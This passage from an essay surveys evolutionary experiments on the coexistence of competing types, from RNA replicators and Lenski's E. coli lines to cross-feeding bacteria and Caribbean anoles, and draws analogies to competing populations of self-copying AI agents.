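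Similarity between competing types delays the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it on its own. In the standard model of random copying, each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the last. If two types start out equally common in a population of 1,000, one of them disappears after about 1,400 generations on average. In a population of a million, this takes about 1.4 million generations. Chesson calls this kind of coexistence unstable because diversity slowly decays.

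A steady supply of new types can balance the loss of old ones. If one newborn in a thousand founds a new type, a population of 1,000 settles at a diversity equivalent to about 3 equally common types (the inverse Simpson concentration), while a population of 100,000 settles at about 200. Large neutral populations can therefore be very diverse, although the types in them keep changing.

The types have to be extremely similar. In the population of 1,000, a type that starts with half the members and a 1% advantage is almost certain to win. Agents that performed a task in exactly the same way and at the same cost might be similar enough, but they would preserve variety in lineage or hidden values, not in what they do.

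### How many types can one environment hold?

Recent theory has not produced a formula for predicting how many niches an environment has. According to *Les Houches lectures on Theoretical Ecology* (2025), the idea of the niche offers little help in determining this number, except by counting the species already there. Hutchinson's plankton and other natural communities often have more species than a simple count of resources would allow.

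The usual rule is that surviving species cannot outnumber their resources, but mathematicians are still working out when it applies. *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators* (2025) poses the problem of how many predator species can coexist on a given number of prey species. Exclusion holds for three predators on two prey, but much of the problem remains open. The paper proposes a computer search for repeating cycles in which every species survives. In a model of microbes, *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (2026) derives conditions under which the full set of species cannot persist. This result is stronger than the usual rule, so even that rule may overestimate how many species can survive.

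In other models, more species coexist than the limit allows. Tao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspecific information use facilitates species coexistence in ecosystems*, found that more predator species can coexist if they use information from one another. This may not contradict Levin, since the information could count as another limiting factor if its effect depends on how common each species is. But it suggests that counting only physical resources, such as chips and electricity, could underestimate how many types of agents a market can hold.

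Shimada and Kaneko (2026), in *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle*, simulated 300 species of microbes that leak and absorb 30 chemicals. The species create resources for one another, much as agents might sell one another data or services. When the populations settled down or cycled regularly, the number of surviving species did not significantly exceed 30, the number of chemicals. In other runs the populations fluctuated chaotically, and where the chaos was most complex, far more than 30 species were present at a typical moment and almost all 300 appeared at some time.

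Few or none of these species were present throughout. Shimada and Kaneko also kept every population above a tiny minimum, to represent migration or mutation, so no species could die out. Their result therefore does not show permanent coexistence in a closed system. The assumption may be more realistic for software, because someone can store an unprofitable agent and restart it when conditions improve. This diversity would depend on people or programs keeping the old copies.

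## RNA molecules selected for fast copying

RNA is a chain molecule that some viruses use to store their genes. It can multiply in a test tube without living cells if it has the right enzyme and raw materials. This lets biologists watch selection act on replicators that need to do almost nothing except multiply.

### The experiment of 1967

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) copied the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, using the virus's copying enzyme, or *replicase*. They added a little of the RNA to a solution of replicase and RNA building blocks, let it multiply for 20 minutes, and moved 0.02 ml of the mixture into a fresh 0.25 ml reaction. Each transfer carried over about 8% of the molecules, so a type of RNA had to multiply roughly twelvefold between transfers to maintain its numbers.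 From the 14th transfer on, they shortened the time between transfers to 15, 10, 7 and then 5 minutes, which favoured whichever molecules the enzyme finished copying first.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, molecules of the original size had disappeared. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and produced new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Shortening explains about a sixfold gain. The rest came from a 2.6-fold increase in the amount of RNA made per minute, which suggested to Mills and colleagues that the molecule also worked better with the enzyme.

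Inside a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase. In the tube, the RNA made no proteins, so these genes only lengthened the copying time. A molecule that lost its replicase gene could still be copied, because the experimenters supplied finished replicase at every transfer and it copied any RNA it recognised. Self-copying computer programs have shrunk for much the same reason. The short RNA molecules must still have kept, or evolved, whatever the replicase required, because it cannot complete the copying cycle on random fragments of the viral RNA.

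The evidence for a takeover is good but incomplete. Mills and colleagues found two size classes of molecule at the ninth and 30th transfers, but only one from the 38th onwards. They sorted the molecules mainly by size, so several sequences of the same length would have looked like a single type. They also described only one line of transfers, so we can't tell whether a second line would have converged on the same short molecule.

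### RNA that makes its own enzyme

Instead of supplying ready-made enzyme, Norikazu Ichihashi's group at the University of Tokyo used RNA that carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase. The group supplies the machinery that reads genes and builds proteins, so an RNA with a working gene, which they call a *host*, can have its own enzyme made and multiply. Copying errors sometimes delete part of the gene, producing a *parasite* that makes no enzyme. The parasite is shorter and faster to copy, and it keeps the end sequences that the enzyme recognises, so it can multiply wherever a host has provided enzyme.

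In a well-mixed tube, parasites could use up the enzyme and leave the hosts unable to multiply. Ichihashi's group therefore kept the RNA in water droplets in oil, each about two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A host does badly when it shares a droplet with a parasite but can multiply undisturbed in a droplet without one. Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues found that the two populations went through the typical host–parasite cycles only when droplets separated the molecules (*Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*).

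In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) ran the system for 120 rounds. In each round they incubated the droplets for five hours, replaced 80% of them with fresh, RNA-free ones, and stirred the rest so that droplets fused and divided. They started with a single type of host, about 2,040 building blocks long. A parasite about 220 building blocks long appeared within two rounds.

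To test whether hosts and parasites had adapted to each other, the researchers mixed pairs from different rounds in equal amounts. When the original host was mixed with a parasite from round 13, the host barely doubled in three hours, while the parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same parasite, which hardly multiplied at all. By then a new parasite had appeared that could multiply 20-fold with the round-99 host. A host from round 115 resisted this parasite too, but was vulnerable to another. The single ancestor had given rise to at least two host lineages and three kinds of parasite.

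The new parasites were about 1,000 and 500 building blocks long, so the shortest molecule no longer had the advantage. Furubayashi and colleagues think the hosts' enzyme had evolved to prefer RNA with a recognition site in the middle of the gene. The short parasite lacked this site, while the longer ones kept part of it. In earlier work where parasites were rare, the host had evolved in one direction, and its evolution soon slowed. This comparison suggests parasites caused the diversification, but the 120-round experiment was run only once.

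### Whether the lineages needed one another

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to round 240. Until about round 190, each host lineage's share swung between almost 0% and almost 100%. After that, three host lineages and two parasite lineages persisted together. Two other runs also diversified and stabilized, but through different mutations. Both branched off from the main run at round 76, so they do not show what would happen from a fresh start.

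The group then tested which types could copy which. They let one host make its enzyme but withheld a building block so that copying could not begin. They then added the missing building block and a second RNA, blocked further enzyme production, and measured how much each RNA multiplied. At round 120, the enzyme of each of the two hosts present copied only its own host, except that host 2's enzyme also copied one parasite. By round 228, host 2's enzyme copied all five types. One parasite had become a specialist that only host 2's enzyme could copy, while the other was a generalist that the enzymes of all three hosts could copy.

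Mizuuchi and colleagues also mixed purified samples of the five types. Host 3 soon disappeared, perhaps because it had depended on an RNA that nobody had isolated, but the other four persisted for at least 22 rounds. In a simulation based on the measured copying rates, removing any one of the four tended to eliminate at least one other:

| Type removed | Types then lost | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
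| Host 1 | Generalist parasite | The specialist parasite is better adapted to host 2 |
| Host 2 | Specialist parasite | No other enzyme copies it |
| Specialist parasite | Host 1 | Host 2 multiplies slightly faster and resists the generalist better |
| Generalist parasite | Host 2, then the specialist parasite | The specialist burdens only host 2, so host 1 wins |

The two hosts could coexist because each parasite held back a different one. Predators give the same protection when they concentrate on whichever type of prey is most common. In the laboratory, however, the group could confirm only the removal of host 2, because each of the other three soon reappeared after being left out, through contamination or new mutations.

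The copying tests and the removals are better evidence that parasites were necessary than the number of types, which would not show this by itself. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* applies the rule about limiting factors to RNA and concludes that four building blocks can support at most four pairs of complementary strands if nothing else regulates the population. The four types that persisted in the purified mixture do not exceed that limit. Simulations of small networks in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* add some support for the need for parasites, because a host with a parasite, or two hosts with a parasite, could sustain themselves over a wider range of copying rates than the other combinations.

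A later experiment by the same group had a very different outcome. *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* reports that the group ran a flow reactor for more than 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations, and diluted the droplets more often (covered in AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction*, 2026). Diversity fell, and in the later stages the populations frequently died out. Tests on individual RNAs showed that diversity fell mainly because the RNAs had less time to copy between dilutions. The extinctions apparently followed the appearance of highly competitive parasites. So even RNA that makes its own enzyme may lose its diversity when turnover is fast, and parasites that help to maintain diversity may destroy the whole population if the dilution schedule changes.

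### A growth law with three outcomes

A simple equation shows how the form of growth affects who survives. Let x be the amount of one type and let it grow at the rate

dx/dt = k·xᵖ,

where k measures how fast the type copies and p describes how growth depends on the amount already present. Dividing by x gives the growth rate per copy, k·xᵖ⁻¹. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, list the three outcomes as survival of the fittest, of the common and of everybody.

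If p is 1, each copy of a given type multiplies at the same rate however many copies there are. The type with the largest k pulls ahead exponentially, and once the total can no longer grow, it drives the others out (competitive exclusion).

If p is greater than 1, copies multiply faster as their type becomes more common, so an early lead can outweigh a higher k. Suppose p is 2, and 100 copies of a type with k = 2 compete with 300 copies of a type with k = 1. The growth rate per copy is proportional to k times the number of copies, which is 200 for the first type and 300 for the second, so the second type wins despite its lower k.

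If p is less than 1, copies multiply faster as their type becomes rarer. Szathmáry and Gladkih showed in 1989 that competing types can then coexist. Take p = 1/2, a fixed total of 1,000 molecules, and two types with k = 2 and k = 1. Their shares stop changing when the growth rates per copy are equal:

2/√x₁ = 1/√x₂, so x₁ = 4x₂.

The type that copies twice as fast settles at 800 molecules and the other at 200. If the slower type fell to 50, each of its molecules would multiply more than twice as fast as each molecule of the faster type, so the slower type would recover and both would persist.

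Even when every type survives, there can be very little diversity. In general, the ratio of the two types settles at (k₁/k₂) raised to the power 1/(1 − p). For a twofold difference in copying speed, the ratio is 4 when p is 0.5, 32 at 0.8, 1,024 at 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at 0.99. Szathmáry, in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, points out that in a finite population a value of p so close to 1 already implies extinction of the slower type, because there cannot be less than one individual.

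### Where p = 1/2 comes from, and when it fails

The law with p = 1/2 describes real molecules. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made the first artificial self-replicating molecule, a short chain that copies itself without an enzyme. A new copy tends to stick to its template, and neither can serve as a template while they are joined. Strands pair more often as their number grows, so at high concentrations the number of free strands and the rate of copying grow only with the square root of the total.

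Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) explain in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* that sub-exponential growth protects diversity only if strands pair mainly with their own type. If they pair just as readily with other types, the faster type still excludes the slower one.

The equation also wrongly implies that no type can ever die out, because with p below 1, the growth rate per copy becomes infinite as a type approaches zero. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, replaced it with a model of strands that pair, separate and copy. In this model, a sufficiently rare type seldom meets its own kind, so it grows exponentially at a finite rate and dies out if that rate is too low. When they reduced the total concentration in a simulated community of ten types, the types died out one after another, leaving only the one that grew fastest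 when rare. Adding raw materials while keeping the total concentration fixed usually reduced diversity too.

Kovács and colleagues also added one type whose free strands never pair with each other, so it grows exponentially. Even where the other types survived, this one accounted for every increase in the total. If it makes up 400 of 1,000 molecules and the capacity then rises to 10,000, the other types still have 600 between them, but their share falls from 60% to 6%. In a changing environment, they may eventually die out by chance. A single exponentially growing newcomer can thus remove most of the diversity from a population of self-limiting types.

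Researchers on the origin of life have often regarded "survival of everybody", in which inferior types never disappear, as a problem because it leaves selection little power to improve the population. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023) reports that chemists have therefore concentrated on making replicators that grow exponentially.

The law does not explain the diversity in Ichihashi's experiments. In the model that Mizuuchi and colleagues fitted, a host alone in a roomy droplet grows in proportion to the square of its amount, because more hosts make more enzyme, which copies more hosts. That corresponds to p = 2, which by itself would favour whichever host was ahead. The hosts coexisted because parasites and shared enzymes made each type's growth depend on the others, and an equation for a single type leaves out that dependence.

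### Which agents resemble which molecules

The tube in Mills and colleagues' experiment resembles a world in which others provide everything an agent needs to multiply and copy any agent that meets a simple condition. For instance, data centres might run copies of every agent that pays, while customers reward cheap answers and cannot recognise careful ones. An agent that used computing time to check its work would be like an RNA molecule carrying a useless coat gene. If each copy also earned the same amount regardless of the number of copies, p would be 1 and the cheapest design would take over. The comparison fails if customers can tell good work from bad, because how well an agent works then affects how often it is copied.

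The Tokyo experiments resemble a world in which agents must produce part of what they need to multiply and cannot keep others from using it. For example, one type of agent might maintain the free software that all types use to start new copies. A type that uses the software without maintaining it would need fewer resources and might spread. Maintainers might respond by adding features that only their own copies can use, other freeloaders would adapt to those, and several types of each could persist. This would require something like the droplets, such as separate companies or networks where maintainers can multiply away from most freeloaders. Turnover would also have to be slow enough for the maintainers to recover, which is doubtful for agents that copy themselves within minutes.

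Agents could also have a p below 1 if copies of one type mainly took customers from each other. A general fall in prices would not be enough, because it would affect rare and common types alike. Szathmáry and von Kiedrowski proposed calculating compound interest with p below 1, so that small fortunes would grow proportionally faster than large ones. Szathmáry asks whether this would require a common tax number to trace assets spread over many bank accounts. Agents could divide their wealth among copies even more easily, and without a central authority nobody could make them count it as one fortune.

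## Bacteria evolving in a flask

The RNA in Mills and colleagues' tube depended on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied, whereas bacteria make their own enzymes. As bacteria feed, they also release substances that other bacteria can eat, so a flask that starts with one food may soon contain several.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from one ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves about 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. They must double about 6.6 times a day to make up for the dilution. Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the populations have reached 75,000 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can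 revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants.

These conditions are close to what the simplest theory of competitive exclusion assumes: one limiting sugar, well-mixed liquid and an unchanging routine. Because the twelve populations never exchange cells, the experiment can show both whether one type takes over within a flask and whether separate flasks converge.

### What the twelve populations have in common

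All twelve populations adapted, quickly at first and then more slowly. By 50,000 generations, a typical population grew about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two competed for the same glucose. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (2023) says that such experiments seem to favour first bacteria that resume growing sooner in fresh liquid, and then bacteria that grow faster.

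Several populations independently acquired mutations in the same genes, such as *spoT*, which helps a cell adjust its growth to the food supply. The project's website, The LTEE, describes two populations whose gene activity changed in similar ways, although only one had a mutation in *spoT*. A mutation in some other gene must have had much the same effect in the second population. The bacteria's gene activity therefore converged more closely than their DNA.

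The main exception involves citrate, a second possible food that has been in the liquid from the start. *E. coli* normally cannot live on citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability after more than 30,000 generations, but none of the other eleven had done so after almost 60,000. So a resource can go unused for tens of thousands of generations because no mutation has let any type use it.

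### Lineages that coexist for thousands of generations

Although the flasks adapted in parallel, one population kept two strains rather than a single best type that lasted until a better one replaced it. According to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* (2024), researchers discovered this exception by accident, when bacteria from the population grew into colonies of two sizes. The large-colony and small-colony strains were *ecotypes*, types adapted to different niches. Both kept evolving, and they coexisted for more than 14,000 generations without a third strain replacing them.

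In *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from samples taken every 500 generations from all twelve populations. In most populations, they found *clades*, groups descended from a common ancestor, that coexisted for a long time. In *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, Li and Barton (2024) put the number at nine of the twelve populations, with some clades coexisting for more than 10,000 generations.

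The evidence for the clades is indirect. The sequencing breaks the DNA of a whole population into short fragments, which show how common each mutation is but not which mutations occur in the same cell. Good and colleagues used a statistical model to infer which mutations occur together from how their frequencies changed over time. Mutations in the same clade tend to rise and fall together, while those in competing clades tend to change in opposite directions. Li and Barton used a different method based on these correlations and found signs of clades that earlier descriptions had missed.

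Each of the coexisting clades probably had an advantage when rare. Two lineages could also last a long time if they were almost equally fit, but these clades are unlikely to have stayed so evenly matched by chance. They kept acquiring beneficial mutations, and a single such mutation can raise fitness by several percent. A lineage that multiplied just 0.1% faster per generation than the other would grow from half the population to 99.9% in about 6,900 generations.

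*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) examined beneficial mutations from the early part of Lenski's experiment and found that their benefit usually depended on how common the mutant was. This doesn't always preserve diversity, since a mutant with a 5% advantage when rare and a 1% advantage when common still takes over. If its advantage instead falls steadily from 5% when rare to minus 2% when nearly universal, it stops spreading at about 71% of the population. Each type can then grow when rare, which meets Chesson's condition for coexistence. The paper suggests that such reversals are common enough for coexistence to arise easily, provided that further adaptation does not eliminate one of the types.

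Further adaptation ended a long coexistence in one of the populations. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tracked 42 mutations in frozen samples covering 20,000 generations. Two clades coexisted for more than 6,000 generations because each had an advantage when rare. That advantage stopped protecting one clade as the other accumulated beneficial mutations, and the unprotected clade died out. Coexistence between agents could end the same way if one type improved faster than the other, even if they had served different customers for years.

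Lost diversity can also return. When researchers isolated one ecotype from populations that contained two and let it evolve alone, it consistently split into two coexisting types again. The new type shared several growth traits with the one it replaced, although the new and original communities differed in other ways relevant to coexistence. This suggests that the environment repeatedly provides similar niches, even if no particular lineage is sure to go on occupying them.

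### How one sugar becomes several foods

In *cross-feeding*, one type lives on another's waste. Frank Rosenzweig and colleagues described a clear example in *Genetics* in 1994. Their bacteria had descended from a single cell and evolved in a *chemostat*, a vessel that receives fresh liquid continuously and loses old liquid at the same rate. Glucose was the only food supplied. The most common type was best at taking up glucose but released acetate and glycerol, which other types lived on.

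*Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* reports that eleven of fifteen chemostat experiments produced genetically different types of bacteria that coexisted for hundreds of generations. When one type releases waste that another can live on, the waste adds a limiting factor. Two types can therefore coexist on one sugar without violating the rule that species cannot outnumber the factors that limit them.

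Kinnersley, Holben and Rosenzweig (2009) later grew the coexisting types separately with little glucose. In *E Unibus Plurum*, they reported 180 genes whose activity differed significantly from the ancestor's. Ninety of these had changed similarly in every type. The other changes were specific to particular types, and 93% of them appeared in the most common one. Types can therefore converge in many respects and still differ enough to coexist.

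The best glucose user leaves acetate for others, probably because adapting to acetate makes a bacterium worse at competing for glucose. *Calibration and analysis of genome-based models for microbial ecology* describes experiments in which both glucose and acetate were present from the start. Two new types evolved. The slow switcher used glucose better than the ancestor but was slow to start eating acetate once the glucose was gone. The fast switcher began eating acetate while some glucose remained, but changes to its acetate pathway made it worse at competing for glucose. The slow switcher spread first, then the fast switcher, and the ancestor disappeared or nearly did.

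The two specialists together displaced the generalist they came from. An agent that both writes and checks reports could similarly lose its customers to one type that only writes and another that only checks. This would happen only if getting better at writing made an agent worse at checking or more expensive to use for it. If one design could do both at no extra cost, a single type might still take over.

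When some bacteria evolve a new way of feeding, they can create an opportunity for others that lack it. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, studied the population that evolved the ability to eat citrate. The citrate eaters released other carbon compounds, and bacteria in the same flask that still could not eat citrate evolved to use them.

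### Still tubes and shaken tubes

Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano showed in *Nature* in 1998 that spatial structure can produce diversity within days. They grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium found in soil and on plants, from a single type in small glass vessels of nutrient broth. In still vessels, it diversified into several forms whose colonies look different on a plate. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that this reliably happens over seven days.

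The ancestral "smooth" form lives throughout the liquid. A "wrinkly" form produces a sticky substance that binds its cells into a mat at the surface. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* reports that researchers found a third, "fuzzy" form making rafts at the surface, which sink and then form again. It had first seemed to live near the bottom, where there is little oxygen. The bacteria create some of the differences between these places. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that the early colonists use up oxygen, leaving less lower down.

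Shaking is a strong test because it removes these differences without changing the food. When experimenters shook vessels that started with one type, no new forms evolved, and when they shook vessels that already contained several forms, the diversity disappeared. Still vessels were therefore necessary for diversity both to arise and to last.

Van Houte, Padfield and colleagues (2020), in *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium*, found the same effect when they let the same species evolve in potting compost. Specialists on particular resources were more likely to evolve in undisturbed compost, while generalists dominated when the researchers added water and mixed it. In a market for agents, a platform that gave every agent access to every customer might have the same effect as mixing, although customers with permanently different needs would still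 provide separate niches.

Outside competitors can also prevent a population from diversifying. In *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (2025), *Pseudomonas* split into smooth and wrinkly forms in every replicate. *E. coli* evolved a second type when grown alone but not beside a competitor, possibly because the competitor already occupied the niche that the second type would have used. If so, a market already full of specialists could keep a new type of agent from diversifying without becoming less diverse overall.

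### Three strains on a plate

In a rock-paper-scissors relation, each of three types beats one and loses to another. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested such a relation in *Nature* in 2002 with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a *colicin*, a toxin that kills sensitive bacteria. A second strain is sensitive. The third is resistant, which slows its growth. *Spatial structure* (2026) sets out the loop:

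- The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain.
- The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain because it does not pay the cost of resistance.
- The resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin costs more than resisting it.

On an undisturbed plate, all three strains persisted. Each strain met only its neighbours, so one that lost ground in one place could gain it in another. Mixing the same strains in a flask changed the outcome, because the toxin reached sensitive bacteria everywhere and eliminated them. Neither remaining strain could then outgrow the resistant one, which displaced the toxin producer and became the only strain left.

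Growing on a surface does not guarantee coexistence. Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, genetically altered the growth rates of three similar strains and let them spread outwards over unoccupied surface. All three coexisted under only some of the conditions the researchers tested.

The strains' relative strength also matters. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (2020) describes three engineered strains in a loop, each making a different toxin that kills the next. Unexpectedly, the strain with the weakest toxin came to dominate. A possible explanation is that a strain with a weak toxin leaves most of its target strain alive, and the target strain kills the only strain that threatens it. Agents that exploited one another's security flaws could form a similar loop, but on a fully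 connected network an attack could reach every vulnerable copy, as the toxin did in the flask.

### Communities that assemble from soil

The experiments described above began with one type or a few. In a study published in *Science* in 2018, Joshua Goldford and colleagues instead began with many wild species and let competition remove most of them. They put bacteria from natural samples into liquids, each containing a single carbon source, and repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into fresh liquid. According to *Nutrient dominance governs the assembly of microbial communities in mixed nutrient environments*, a later study by the same group, stable communities of several species routinely formed. Communities grown on the same carbon source contained similar families of bacteria, but the genera and species within those families varied widely.

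Cross-feeding explains much of this pattern. According to *Metabolic similarity and the predictability of microbial community assembly* (2023), communities grown on glucose contained two main groups in similar proportions. One grows rapidly on glucose and releases acetate, and the other lives mostly on acetate and similar waste. The communities converged on these two roles even when different species filled them. Agents might likewise settle into the same few lines of work in every market, with different companies' agents winning in each market.

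Some of the variation between communities comes from chance. *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology* points out that even identical flasks may receive different rare species from the same sample. *Diverse Microbial Communities Assemble on Both Recalcitrant and Labile Carbon Sources* (2026) found that diverse communities formed on carbon sources that are hard to digest as well as on easy ones.

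These experiments are short, however. In the later study of mixed nutrients, the researchers diluted the bacteria 125-fold every two days, ten times in all, which allows about 70 generations. Over that time, a species with a 1% advantage per generation would grow only from half to about two thirds of the bacteria in its role. Some of the species that shared a role may therefore have been excluding one another too slowly to notice. The two roles are better evidence of lasting coexistence than the total number of species.

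### How many types one environment supports

Populations that start from a single type and a single food usually end up with no more than two or three types, and some stay at one. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether stable coexistence is as general as Lenski's experiments with bacteria suggest. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that, even without shaking, only about 10% of 1,000 yeast populations evolved stable coexistence between cells that stuck to the wall and cells that grew at the bottom.

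Many experiments may end too early for coexisting clades to appear. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found none in several kinds of bacteria after up to about 3,000 generations in well-mixed flasks. In Lenski's experiment, new clades took about 16,000 generations to emerge on average. Agents that copied themselves every hour would reach 16,000 generations in less than two years, but they would also need a source of useful variation, which mutation provides in bacteria.

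The small number of types is surprising given how many wastes bacteria could exchange. *An enormous potential for niche construction through bacterial cross-feeding* argues that cross-feeding could create a very large number of niches even in a uniform environment. One reason these niches might add little diversity is that each successive type has much less food. If each type releases a fifth of the carbon it takes in, a second type lives on 20% of the original supply, a third on 4% and a fourth on 0.8%. If their numbers are in proportion to their food, the four types amount to an effective number of only about 1.85. The later types are also rare enough to die out by chance in a small population.

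Coexistence can also become more stable while diversity falls. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* (2025) studied *E. coli* and yeast that had evolved together for 4,000 generations. The evolved pairs quickly returned to a stable balance from a wide range of starting proportions, but replacing either partner with its ancestor disrupted the coexistence. *E. coli*'s share rose from roughly 35–55% in the ancestral pair to roughly 85–95% in the evolved pairs. At 90%, the effective number of types is about 1.4, compared with 2 for an even split.

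Two types that need each other may be less secure than two that use different foods. *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia* (2026) revisited pairs of *E. coli* strains in which each strain needed an amino acid that only the other made. In an earlier experiment, most of these pairs declined until researchers could no longer detect any growth, and only a minority kept fairly stable numbers. Similarly, if two types of AI agent each needed the other's services to work, the failure of one could eliminate both.

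In mice, the same species has shown both lasting diversity and repeated takeovers. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed *E. coli* that researchers had introduced into the gut. In mice with no resident *E. coli*, the introduced bacteria split into ecotypes that lasted more than 6,000 generations. In mice with a resident strain, one type after another took over the introduced population, which also acquired genes by *horizontal transfer*, the passing of traits between existing organisms. The comparison covers only a few mice and does not show that gene transfer caused the takeovers. But agents can copy useful tools and prompts from one another far more easily than bacteria can exchange genes, so they might also go through repeated takeovers rather than settle into lasting niches.

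## Caribbean lizards and convergent evolution

The twelve *E. coli* populations started from one strain and grew under the same routine, which made parallel changes likely. Convergence in the wild is harder to predict because habitats differ in many ways and lineages have far more time to diverge. One of the best-studied cases involves anoles, small lizards of the genus *Anolis*, on the Caribbean islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico.

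### Six kinds of specialist

Several anole species usually live side by side, each in its own part of the vegetation. Biologists call these habitat specialists *ecomorphs* and name them after where they usually live. Twig anoles have short legs, a gripping tail and a lichen-like pattern, and they creep slowly. Crown giants live in the treetops. According to Williams (1983), they grow to more than 100 mm, while twig anoles stay below 50 mm.

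Losos, Glor and colleagues, in *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence*, counted the species of each kind:

| Specialist | Cuba | Hispaniola | Jamaica | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown-giant | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trunk-crown | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Trunk | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trunk-ground | 14 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Twig | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass-bush | 15 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Found on one island only | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
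| Total | 58 | 41 | 7 | 10 |

Even experienced biologists would struggle to tell Cuba's twig anoles from Puerto Rico's, but the two are not close relatives. DNA from 132 of the 154 Caribbean species indicates that the ecomorphs evolved separately on each island. Most evolved only once within an island.

Losos and colleagues suggest that the first lineage to fill a niche keeps others out. Introduced anoles fit this idea, since they spread where no similar species lives and fail to spread where one does. Competition can also push a species into a different niche. Science in the Classroom's *There's a new kid in town* describes small islands in Florida where native anoles moved to higher perches after a related species invaded. Within about 20 generations, the native anoles had evolved larger toepads.

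The family tree is good evidence that the islands converged, but it is based on DNA from living species only, so it cannot rule out that some lineages displaced others in the distant past. If one lineage of twig anoles replaced another ten million years ago, the tree would still show a single origin.

### Testing for more than chance

Among a hundred species, some will look alike by chance. Biologists had also defined the ecomorphs partly by appearance, so showing that members of an ecomorph look alike proves little. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues therefore tested whole faunas, including the species that fit no ecomorph, in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013). They measured 100 of the islands' 119 species, recording traits such as body, tail and leg length and the number of sticky pads on the toes (Yong, *Lookalike Lizards and the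 Predictability of Evolution*, 2013).

For each lizard species, Jonathan Losos and his colleagues found the most similar species on any other island and calculated how different the two were. They compared the average difference with the results of many simulations. Losos explains in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013) that the real average was much smaller than chance would produce.

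They also estimated how many *adaptive peaks*, or favoured combinations of traits, the lizards had evolved towards. Ingram and Mahler, in *SURFACE*, set out the method, which models a trait X, such as leg length, as

dX = α(θ − X) dt + σ dB.

Here θ is the favoured value, α measures how quickly a lineage approaches it, and σ dB is random change. On average, a lineage covers half the remaining distance to θ in time ln 2/α. If that time is two million years and the favoured leg length is 40 mm, a lineage that starts at 60 mm should reach about 50 mm after two million years and 45 mm after four.

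The program starts with a model in which all species share one peak. It then adds shifts to new peaks on the branches of the family tree, one at a time, as long as each improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Next it merges peaks wherever a simpler model with a shared peak does better. If it finds ten shifts but only six distinct peaks, some lineages must have reached the same peak independently. Ingram and Mahler recommend also running the program on data simulated without true convergence, because it sometimes finds convergence there too. The anoles showed substantially more convergence than chance would explain.

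The method infers peaks from body measurements, not from what the lizards eat or where they live. It also assumes that α and σ are the same across the whole family tree. Researchers using other methods have also found convergence, but their results are less tidy. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* reports significant convergence in five of the six ecomorphs, with trunk anoles the exception. *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton of Greater Antillean Anolis*, which covers the skeletons of 95 species, describes the convergence as moderate but consistent. Crown-giant, twig and grass-bush anoles each had distinctive skeletons, while those of the other three ecomorphs overlapped.

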